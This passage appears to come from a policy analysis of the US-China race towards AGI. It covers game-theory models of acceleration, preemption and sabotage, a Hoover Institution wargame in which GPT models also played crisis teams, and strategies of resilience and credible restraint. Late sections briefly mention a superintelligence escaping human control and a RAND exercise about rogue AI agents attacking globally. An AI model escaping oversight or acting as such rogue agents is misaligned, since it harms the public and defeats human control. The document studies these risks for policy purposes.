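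Accelerating against a slower rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), at a cost of *c*. If the gain exceeds the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If the cost is larger, it is a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

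Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The gain from accelerating is then 24.

| What the two countries do | Payoffs if the shared cost is 10 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 74 for that country, 26 for the other | 44 for that country, −4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

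Once its rival has accelerated, a country gains 24 by accelerating too, whichever cost applies, because it will bear the shared cost anyway. Fear of disaster therefore restrains a country only if it thinks its rival may also be holding back.

This is the trust problem that Katzke and Futerman described. In this game, a country needs less trust in its rival to cooperate when the disaster would be worse. If the shared loss is 40, the country should keep to the baseline when it sees more than a 60% chance that its rival will too. If the loss is 240, that threshold falls to 10%.

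Abraham and colleagues then model the race over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and if it doesn't, both countries benefit from their progress so far. Slower research can sustain cooperation if its benefits before AGI arrives are large enough.

If two countries each choose a pace at the start and keep to it, and the shared cost is 10, accelerating alone brings a net advantage of 14 once AGI arrives. To make up for this, the baseline must yield more than acceleration in earlier rounds.

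| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Extra return per round that slower research must bring |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 14 |

Slower research might be more profitable if customers preferred reliable systems, or if a country earned more by spreading existing AI through its economy. But the advantage needed to make slowing down worthwhile rises steeply as AGI gets closer. An agreement that suited both countries for years could break down when it mattered most, shortly before AGI.

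Cooperation is easier if countries can respond to what their rivals do. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", under which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. The country that accelerates first has an advantage for only one round. In the example with a shared cost of 10, this threat makes cooperation stable if AGI has less than a 42% chance of arriving in any round, even if fast and slow research bring equal benefits before AGI arrives.

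A round is effectively the time it takes to notice cheating and respond, so this result supports inspections. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any three-month period, a country that detects cheating within three months faces a 10% chance that AGI arrives first, well below the 42% limit. For a country that needs 18 months, the chance is 47%, so the threat fails because the limit is exceeded.

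The model also assumes that both countries agree about the rewards and dangers. If the United States put the shared cost at 40 but China put it at 10, China would accelerate in the single-round game whatever the United States did. An American government that understood this would accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the second country might gain more than the first, perhaps by learning from its work. In that case, neither would have a reason to hurry.

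### The threshold for a nuclear first strike

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that states already racing towards AGI will ignore a shared catastrophe, however large. To show how this differs from a nuclear standoff, he calculates how valuable victory would have to be to justify a nuclear first strike.

Let *V* be the value of victory and *p* the chance that the strike disarms the rival. Striking costs *I*, and if it fails, retaliation does damage *D*. The expected value of striking is

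*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*.

If the state waits, peace continues, which Tan values at 0. The state is indifferent between striking and waiting when the two values are equal. Solving for *V* gives the threshold

*V** = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, victory must be worth more than (10 + 100) / 0.9, or about 122. If it has a 10% chance, victory must be worth more than (10 + 900) / 0.1, or 9,100. Secure retaliatory forces deter an attack by keeping *p* low, and more destructive weapons deter it by raising *D*.

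The formula treats waiting as safe, whereas Ellsberg's calculation included the danger of being struck. Suppose a state that waits has a 5% chance of suffering the same damage *D*. With a 90% chance of a successful strike, the threshold falls from 122 to 67. If the chance of suffering *D* by waiting is 10% instead, the threshold falls to 11 and no longer depends on *D*, because the state is as likely to suffer the damage by waiting as by striking.

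### Why a shared catastrophe might not restrain racers

In Tan's model, the racers towards AGI also get no protection from waiting. Each must decide whether to deploy its system before its rival does. Economists call moving first in this way preemption, although it involves no attack.

Let *a* be the probability that the system is safe. The state that deploys first has an expected payoff of *aV* − (1 − *a*)*D* − *I*. In the simplest version, the other state gets nothing if the system is safe and suffers the same catastrophe as the first state if it is not, so its expected payoff is −(1 − *a*)*D*.

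When Tan sets these two values equal, the catastrophe term appears on both sides and cancels out, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. A state prefers to deploy first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*a*.

The table uses the same costs as before. The second column gives the value above which a state would rather deploy first than let its rival deploy first, and the third gives the value above which it would rather deploy than have nobody deploy. The last column gives the threshold for a planner who counts both states' losses.

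| Chance that the system is safe | Better to deploy first than second | Better for the winner than no deployment | Better for both states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 122 | 233 |
| 50% | 20 | 1,020 | 2,020 |
| 10% | 100 | 9,100 | 18,100 |

Tan calls the range between the second and third columns, in which states race against their own interests, the "suicide region". For example, if AGI were worth 50 and had a 90% chance of being safe, each state would expect to lose by deploying it, but would lose more by letting its rival go first. A worse catastrophe widens this region. A tenfold increase in *D* would raise the winner's own threshold from 122 to 1,122 but leave the racing threshold at 11.

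The third column matches the nuclear formula exactly when *p* and *a* are equal. The two situations differ only in what happens if a state waits. Waiting preserves the peace in the nuclear standoff, but in Tan's race it means that the rival deploys an equally dangerous system.

Delay would still be valuable if both states could wait, but a state that waited alone would only let its rival win. Tan assumes that safety research raises the chance of a safe system quickly at first and then more slowly. At one possible rate, the chance would be 39% after one year, 63% after two and 90% after about four and a half.

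Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues reach a different result because the countries in their model choose before the race begins, while those in his are already racing. In both models, once a country's rival has accelerated, the shared loss no longer affects that country's choice. The models differ on whether both countries can still hold back.

The same difference changes what the models imply about an AI accident that kills many people but leaves civilization intact. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, such an accident could raise *c* enough to make cooperation stable. Tan expects it to do little by itself, because both racers would revise *D* upwards and the change would cancel out. It could slow the race in his model if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance through new liability rules.

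### If waiting lowers the risk

Tan's result weakens as soon as there is some chance that the rival will not deploy. Suppose that if a state waits, its rival deploys with probability *r*, and otherwise nobody does. The threshold becomes

(*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)*D*) / *a*.

| Chance that the rival deploys if a state waits | Value of AGI above which deploying is better, if *a* is 90% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11 |
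| 90% | 22 |
| 50% | 67 |
| 0% | 122 |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the rival will hold back (*r* = 90%) doubles the threshold and makes it depend again on the size of the catastrophe, *D*. A tenfold increase in *D* then raises the threshold from 22 to 122. Tan's claim that *D* is irrelevant therefore holds only if a state's restraint has no effect on the total risk.

That condition is more realistic in a crowded race. If five other developers each had an independent 50% chance of deploying, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did. The threshold would then be about 14, close to Tan's original figure. An agreement between two leaders would do little to restrain them if several others could soon take their place.

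Waiting can also seem to increase the risk. If a state believes that its own system has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe and its rival's has a 15% chance, deploying first appears to save lives. With *D* at 1,000, the 5-point difference adds 50 to the value of going first, so the state would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and he sees the same reasoning among AI company leaders who say they must stay at the frontier because others would be less careful. Both rivals can hold this belief, although they cannot both be right. When they do, greater fear of catastrophe speeds up the race. A shared, credible way to test safety might remove the motive by showing both sides how their systems compare.

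Monitoring can also help by showing that the rival cannot deploy for years. The leader can then stop worrying about being second and wait until deployment is worthwhile regardless of the race. But monitoring might show a trailing state that it is about to lose, and Tan warns that this state might then rush out an unsafe system.

He would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the benefits of AGI. In the example with a 90% chance of safety, the losing state would have to receive about 48% of the prize for the racing threshold to match the planner's threshold of 233. This is a rough guide to how much ownership the states would have to share, and the agreement works only if the losing state trusts the winner to honor it.

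Tan also suggests requiring developers to deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed a system without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to make developers' threshold match the planner's. He accepts that nobody could deposit enough to cover global ruin, though smaller deposits might discourage developers from risking lesser disasters. For a deposit to deter a government trying to win the race, some authority would also have to be able to keep that government's money.

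### If sabotage is possible

Tan's racers cannot interfere with each other. If one state could reliably sabotage its rival, it could wait more safely and would have more reason to be careful. With a 50% chance of stopping the rival, *r* would be 50% and the threshold for deploying would rise from 11 to 67.

The result changes if both states can sabotage each other. Suppose each has a 50% chance of stopping any deployment, and nobody deploys if the attempt fails. A state then faces the same chance of catastrophe whether it makes the attempt itself or leaves it to its rival, so *D* cancels out again. The threshold rises only to 22, because a project that costs 10 now has half the chance of success.

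Sabotage that worked 90% of the time would raise this threshold to 111. Mutual sabotage could therefore restrain a race by making projects likely to fail, as supporters of MAIM hope, but it would have to be very reliable. The calculation also treats sabotage as stopping a project permanently. If sabotage only delays a project by a few months, *r* soon rises again, and so does the pressure to deploy.

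Physical attacks would also risk nuclear retaliation, which these figures leave out. A complete model would need to include the choices in all three papers, since a government can race, hold back, sabotage or strike, and can change course as it learns what its rival is doing.

The calculations would still depend on unknown numbers. All three models need an estimate of how much power AGI would bring, which is one of the four variables in Burdette and Demelash's framework. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This would make them less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to take the danger of losing control of it seriously.

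### The Hoover Institution's crisis game

Simulations can test whether people behave as these models assume. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran one about an AI weapon in a crisis over Taiwan. The sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024, according to the archive record, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas). The players came from government, the military, industry and universities.

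In the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), players acted as senior American officials advising the president. The scenario is set in 2026. China has held exercises that resemble an invasion of Taiwan, and the United States has sent an aircraft carrier group to the area. Chinese militia boats crowd a damaged American destroyer and fire light weapons at a helicopter bringing more security staff to the ship. Nobody is hurt, and the American commander does not fire back.

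The commander asks to use a new AI system that coordinates the ships' defences. It has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It can choose targets and fire by itself or leave the final decision to a person. Full autonomy makes the ships 25–30% more effective in combat. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

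*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from a wargame with 214 participants in 48 teams. The organizers randomly varied the AI system's accuracy and how well its crew had been trained. After the teams recommended rules for using the system, the president authorized it regardless of their advice, and it misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese militia. Some teams then faced a China that wanted to escalate, and others a China that wanted to keep the status quo.

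The weapon's accuracy and its crew's training had no statistically significant effect on the teams' choices, but China's behaviour did. This suggests that in a crisis, officials may pay more attention to a rival's apparent intentions than to the technical odds that determine the results of the game models.

With only 48 teams, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even if 18 of 24 teams with a more accurate system had chosen an action, compared with 12 of 24 with a less accurate one, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test.

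The researchers also used three OpenAI language models to simulate the teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets, while GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three to fire on Chinese vessels.

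GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, even though these included an order to avoid escalation. Describing the players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. The simulated discussions also contained far too little disagreement. These language models are now old, so their behavior is weak evidence about current systems, but the results show why researchers need to check simulated officials against real ones.

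### What simulations cannot show

The Hoover game tested how people would manage an AI weapon in a crisis, not whether they would attack a rival to stop it from building AGI. Predd and colleagues came closer to studying sabotage with a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. A model in which each side always knows who attacked it leaves out the difficulty of choosing a response when the attacker is uncertain.

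Rivals may also misread moves meant to be reassuring. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. In the models, by contrast, holding back is a clear choice that both sides understand the same way.

An exercise can reveal a misunderstanding like this, but not how often it would happen in real life. Participants know that nobody will die. Real leaders would have secret intelligence, domestic opponents and more time to change their minds. The Hoover sample also leaned towards the American perspective, so it is weak evidence about decisions in Beijing. Designers also shape the results by deciding which options players have and when a crisis begins.

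Software makes it easy to run a game many times. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players represent two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. Writing in *War on the Rocks*, League and Dawson call for experiments that control the variables, repeat each game many times and calibrate the AI players, warning that the results otherwise remain anecdotes.

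Running a simulation repeatedly can show how consistently an AI system behaves under given rules, but not whether a president would behave the same way. In a 2024 Taiwan exercise described in George Mason University's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), an AI version of a national security council sometimes ignored direct questions, but it also sometimes proposed responses that human decision-makers would have adopted if they had thought of them. Such a system may be more useful for finding options that planners have missed than for estimating the probability of war.

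## Restraint and resilience without threats of sabotage

In the game models, states race or attack largely because waiting looks dangerous. Several researchers, most of them at RAND, want the United States to make waiting safer by protecting American society and the AI industry against attack and by reassuring China about American intentions. Their plans don't require a world authority, a rush for dominance or a standing threat to sabotage Chinese projects.

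### Riding out the arrival of AGI

Frelinger and Mueller call their strategy AGI Rideout. They think an all-out race is dangerous because it is driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options as possible afterwards.

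Part of the strategy is to make the AI industry harder to disrupt. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review of the Rideout paper, the measures include hardening and dispersing infrastructure, adding spare capacity and protecting key staff. *Securing the Stack*, a 2026 report from the American Security Project, explains that federal agencies and the armed forces increasingly rely on AI, so a failure in a data centre could spread to other vital systems.

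The strategy would also prepare American forces to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons, so that the adversary could not count on a new weapon for an easy victory. The review describes two bodies proposed for this work, a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military uses and a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures.

Chinese missiles already threaten American bases and ships in the western Pacific. To make American forces harder to overwhelm, Fearon's chapter for Kreps and colleagues suggests protecting conventional missiles in the same way as nuclear ones, by putting them on submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, and adding backup communications. Fearon also guesses that AI will help defenders more than invaders, because invaders have to cross ground where better sensors can find them.

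Frelinger and Mueller do not favor a sprint to win the AI race because, according to the blog review, they think the case for it relies on too many assumptions at once: that the United States will get there first, that the benefits will come quickly, that they will last, that rivals will not attack, and that society will cope with the disruption. If each of these five assumptions independently had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 33%.

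Rideout also does not call for slowing the race, so it does not depend on a treaty, and American companies could go on developing AI as fast as they liked. But the competitive pressure that leads them to cut corners on safety would remain.

### Mutual restraint, assurance and resilience

In February 2026, Mazarr proposed a related strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would support the promise by being open about their policies and cooperating against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others.

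The government would gather more intelligence on Chinese AI and on early signs of misuse or loss of control, and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. The central element of this approach is resilience. Besides hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, the government would improve cybersecurity throughout society, train the public, and prepare essential services to keep operating when some of their systems fail.

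Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance unevenly across fields. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too complex and random for greater intelligence to bring steady gains, and factories will still need time to make new products. He therefore doubts that either country will have a single moment when it can impose its will on the other. He instead expects a growing series of smaller dangers, such as AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, which neither country could prevent by bombing the other's data centres.

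Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" more broadly in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. They argue that a Chinese lead in AI should worry the United States only if it is large enough to threaten American territory, which nuclear deterrence still protects. On this view, Washington could invest at home and rely less on punitive trade measures. Their proposal mainly addresses American fears, while Mazarr also wants to reduce Chinese fears.

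### How protection and reassurance prevent attacks

Resilience reduces the gain from a first strike, and assurance reduces a state's fear of being struck. Ellsberg's calculation includes both. In the earlier worked example, a state whose strike has an 80% chance of disarming its rival should attack if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 28%. Suppose it puts that chance at 35%. If the rival's defences cut the strike's chance of success to 60%, the threshold rises to 46% and the state should wait. If the strike's chance of success stays at 80% but reassurance lowers the state's estimate of being attacked to 20%, it should also wait.

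| Measure | Main effect | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening, hiding and dispersing data centres | Less gain from striking | An attack destroys less |
| Spare capacity and backups | Less gain from striking | Work resumes sooner |
| Countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons | Less gain from striking | A surprise weapon is less decisive |
| Protected means of retaliation | Less gain from striking | The attacker still suffers heavy losses |
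| Stronger public services and cybersecurity | Less gain from striking | A cyberattack is less likely to paralyse the country |
| Promises not to attack AI projects | Less fear of being struck | Each side has some evidence of the other's intentions |
| Restraint in using new AI capabilities | Less fear of being struck | The leader's conduct supports its promises |
| Better intelligence about rivals | Less fear of being struck | Governments can check alarming rumours |
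| Keeping up in AI | Less fear of being struck | Neither side expects to be at the other's mercy |

The same reasoning applies to preventive attacks on AI projects. Suppose an attacker has a 70% chance of destroying any one data centre, and the project needs only one to survive. With three independent sites, the chance of stopping the project falls to 34%, below the 44% the trailing state in the earlier example would need to attack openly. But three complete sites cost about three times as much as one, and the review casts doubt on the RAND paper's description of Rideout as relatively cheap.

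Protecting the targets is especially useful against sabotage. A government can threaten to retaliate for a missile strike, but Mueller points out in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues that such a threat is less believable if the attacker can act secretly and deny responsibility.

American resilience reduces China's gain from attacking the United States, but it does not protect China from an American attack. For that, China would need its own defences or a reason to trust American promises.

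### The fear of being trampled

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "trampling" to mean using an AI-enabled decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. A government that expected this might risk nuclear escalation by starting a preventive war, because it thought it would otherwise lose its independence.

Patell and Guest want the United States to show that it would not trample its adversaries even if it could. They think this would make the United States safer by lowering the risk of a very destructive war, and they compare it to Cold War decisions to design American nuclear forces for stability. American promises would also have to cover AI built by companies, because adversaries may not distinguish it from the government's. Chinese military researchers, for instance, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as evidence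 of American state power.

In their model, how much reassurance a rival needs depends on what it would lose from a preventive war (*c*) and from being trampled (*V*). A rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage should refrain from war only if it puts the chance of American aggression at *c*/*V* or less. If the losses are 10 from war and 100 from being trampled, the limit is 10%.

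That calculation assumes that the war would certainly stop the American project and that the project would otherwise certainly succeed. Relaxing both assumptions makes the rival easier to reassure. The table shows how likely American aggression must be before the rival should attack.

| Rival's estimate of the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage | Preventive war always works | Preventive war works half the time |
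|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% | 80% |

Resilience moves the rival from the left column to the right, so a less convincing promise may be enough. The promise may also not need to be permanent, because a rival that expects to catch up in a few years only needs to believe that it will be safe until then.

### Why a leader's promise is hard to believe

A state that may soon be unstoppable has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it intends to keep the promise. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest divide into two difficulties.

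The "power shift problem" is that a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may be trivial once AI has made that country far richer and stronger. Suppose the United States deposited assets worth 5% of its annual output that it would forfeit if it broke its promise. If AI then made its economy ten times larger, the deposit would be worth only 0.5% of annual output.

The "type shift problem" is that leaders and their aims change. A president might sincerely promise restraint and then lose office, or become more ambitious once domination looks easy. Nobody has held that much power before, so past behaviour is a poor guide to how a leader would use it.

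Making a large sacrifice in advance does not solve either problem. It can show that a state is determined to fight, because a bluffing state might not think the sacrifice worthwhile. But a state that secretly planned to overpower its rival would gladly make the same sacrifice to appear peaceful, since avoiding an early war would let it complete its plan. It might be willing to sacrifice more than an honest state would.

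Current American policy makes the promise even harder to believe. The National Security Strategy states that AI "will decide the future of military power", as the CSIS essay notes. Quaranto writes in the University of Notre Dame's *Peace Policy* that in January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military ...".

### Making the promise costly to break

A promise is more convincing if the leading country would be penalized for breaking it. In Patell and Guest's model, even an aggressive leader will keep its word if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. Damage to the country's reputation is unlikely to be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

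Some domestic measures could further discourage a first strike. Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to use force, or forbid the Pentagon to use its most restrictive secrecy rules for AI-derived weapons. Such laws would have to be worded to suit the technology. For example, a 2014 bill would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were likely to last more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in hours.

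Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI systems should behave. But training does not make systems follow these documents reliably, and a government could change the documents. Even a system that refused to help attack another country might help build a successor that would. Preventing this in every later generation could make it harder for people to correct a system that had gone wrong.

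Patell and Guest also consider stronger measures, which they describe as speculative:

- As in Bostrom's investment plan, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country, which could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise.
- Engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack or switch themselves off inside another country's territory. Rivals would have to verify that the United States had no large arsenal without these limits.
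- An automatic mechanism could cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. It would need protection against an adversary that faked the evidence.

The last idea has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But restoring sanctions is much less drastic than disabling part of a country's own armed forces. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they doubt that the case for doing so is clear.

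They expect any one ordinary measure to be too weak, but think several together might be enough if the rival is uncertain about American capabilities and aims. They think ordinary measures would probably fail if the rival is convinced that the United States will soon be able to overpower it and wants to.

### Defending against weapons nobody has seen

A government can protect a power station from drones, but it cannot design a specific defence against a weapon nobody has imagined. Frelinger and Mueller propose developing countermeasures quickly as new threats appear, and Mazarr expects gradual progress to leave time for this.

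That time depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose one country is six months behind another. If AI capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* describes rapid self-improvement as the main weakness of Rideout, because a country might ride out the transition and then be unable to compete.

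Researchers disagree about whether a leader could keep its advantage. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* contrasts the view that rivals would catch up through investment and imitation with the view that AGI could let the leader make its lead permanent. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks the first mover's advantage in cyber conflict is "significant but perishable" (ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*). Resilience is most useful if the advantage is temporary, since a country that can keep operating for a few months may outlast it.

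Countermeasures also require warning. The blog review says the RAND paper contradicts itself by doubting that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI while relying on intelligence agencies to spot dangerous uses of it. But the two tasks differ, because a new missile or drone fleet needs tests, factories and trained crews, which spies can look for. A cyberweapon may need none of these, so the objection is much stronger for cyberattacks, which AI could produce fastest.

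General preparations can help even when the weapon is unknown. Backup power and printed instructions are useful after many kinds of attack, and submarines allow a country to retaliate no matter which weapon was used against it. These measures may not save everything of value, but they can prevent an attacker from winning safely.

### When defences look like preparation for attack

China might see protected American data centres as a sign that the United States was preparing to pull ahead in AI and dominate it. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction expect this reaction, so they want data centres to stay exposed. Under Rideout, by contrast, exposed data centres invite attack.

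Each side of the debate over protecting data centres has a good Cold War analogy, and both may apply to the same building. Protecting a data centre that runs hospitals or military communications is like protecting a missile submarine, because it helps a country survive an attack. Protecting one that is training a superintelligence is more like building a large missile defence, which could make it safe for its owner to strike first.

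Mazarr proposes combining protection with promises, openness and better intelligence, which would give China more evidence that the defences were not part of a plan to attack. Washington could also begin by protecting hospitals, power grids and communications, which would be less threatening than fortifying training sites. But openness has limits, because an attacker could use detailed information about hidden or dispersed sites.

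Reassurance can also cause alarm. Patell and Guest warn that new American rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that the Pentagon expects to have such weapons soon. They still think the benefits would probably outweigh this risk, because the rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive breakthrough.

### Accidents that restraint cannot prevent

An American promise not to attack China would not bind a superintelligence that escaped American control. Delaney considers such an escape no better for China than American domination.

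Suppose China fully believes the promise and values a peaceful American victory at 0 and loss of control at −100. If it sees a 10% chance of loss of control, waiting is worth −10, which is no worse than a successful attack in the earlier example. If it sees a 50% chance, waiting is worth −50, and an open attack is better if it has more than a 56% chance of success. China would then need evidence that the American project was safe as well as that Washington was peaceful.

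Mazarr includes AI alignment and control in his resilience programme, and wants intelligence agencies to look for early signs of trouble. The agencies would also need to establish who or what was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* identified this as a key need in the exercise about rogue AI agents.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives countries a selfish reason to take accidents seriously. Jackson expects some failures to be inevitable as people connect unpredictable AI agents to complex systems, and argues that a country that manages them well could overtake one that adopted advanced AI sooner. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, but accidents reduce this by 40 for the early adopter and by 10 for a more careful country. If the careful country starts two years later, its total net benefits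 match the early adopter's six years after the early adopter began.

This argument applies to accidents that a country can survive and learn from. Backup data centres and emergency services would do little against a superintelligence that could defeat every attempt to stop it. To prevent that outcome, governments would have to stop developers from building systems they could not control, but Rideout does not limit the pace of AI development.
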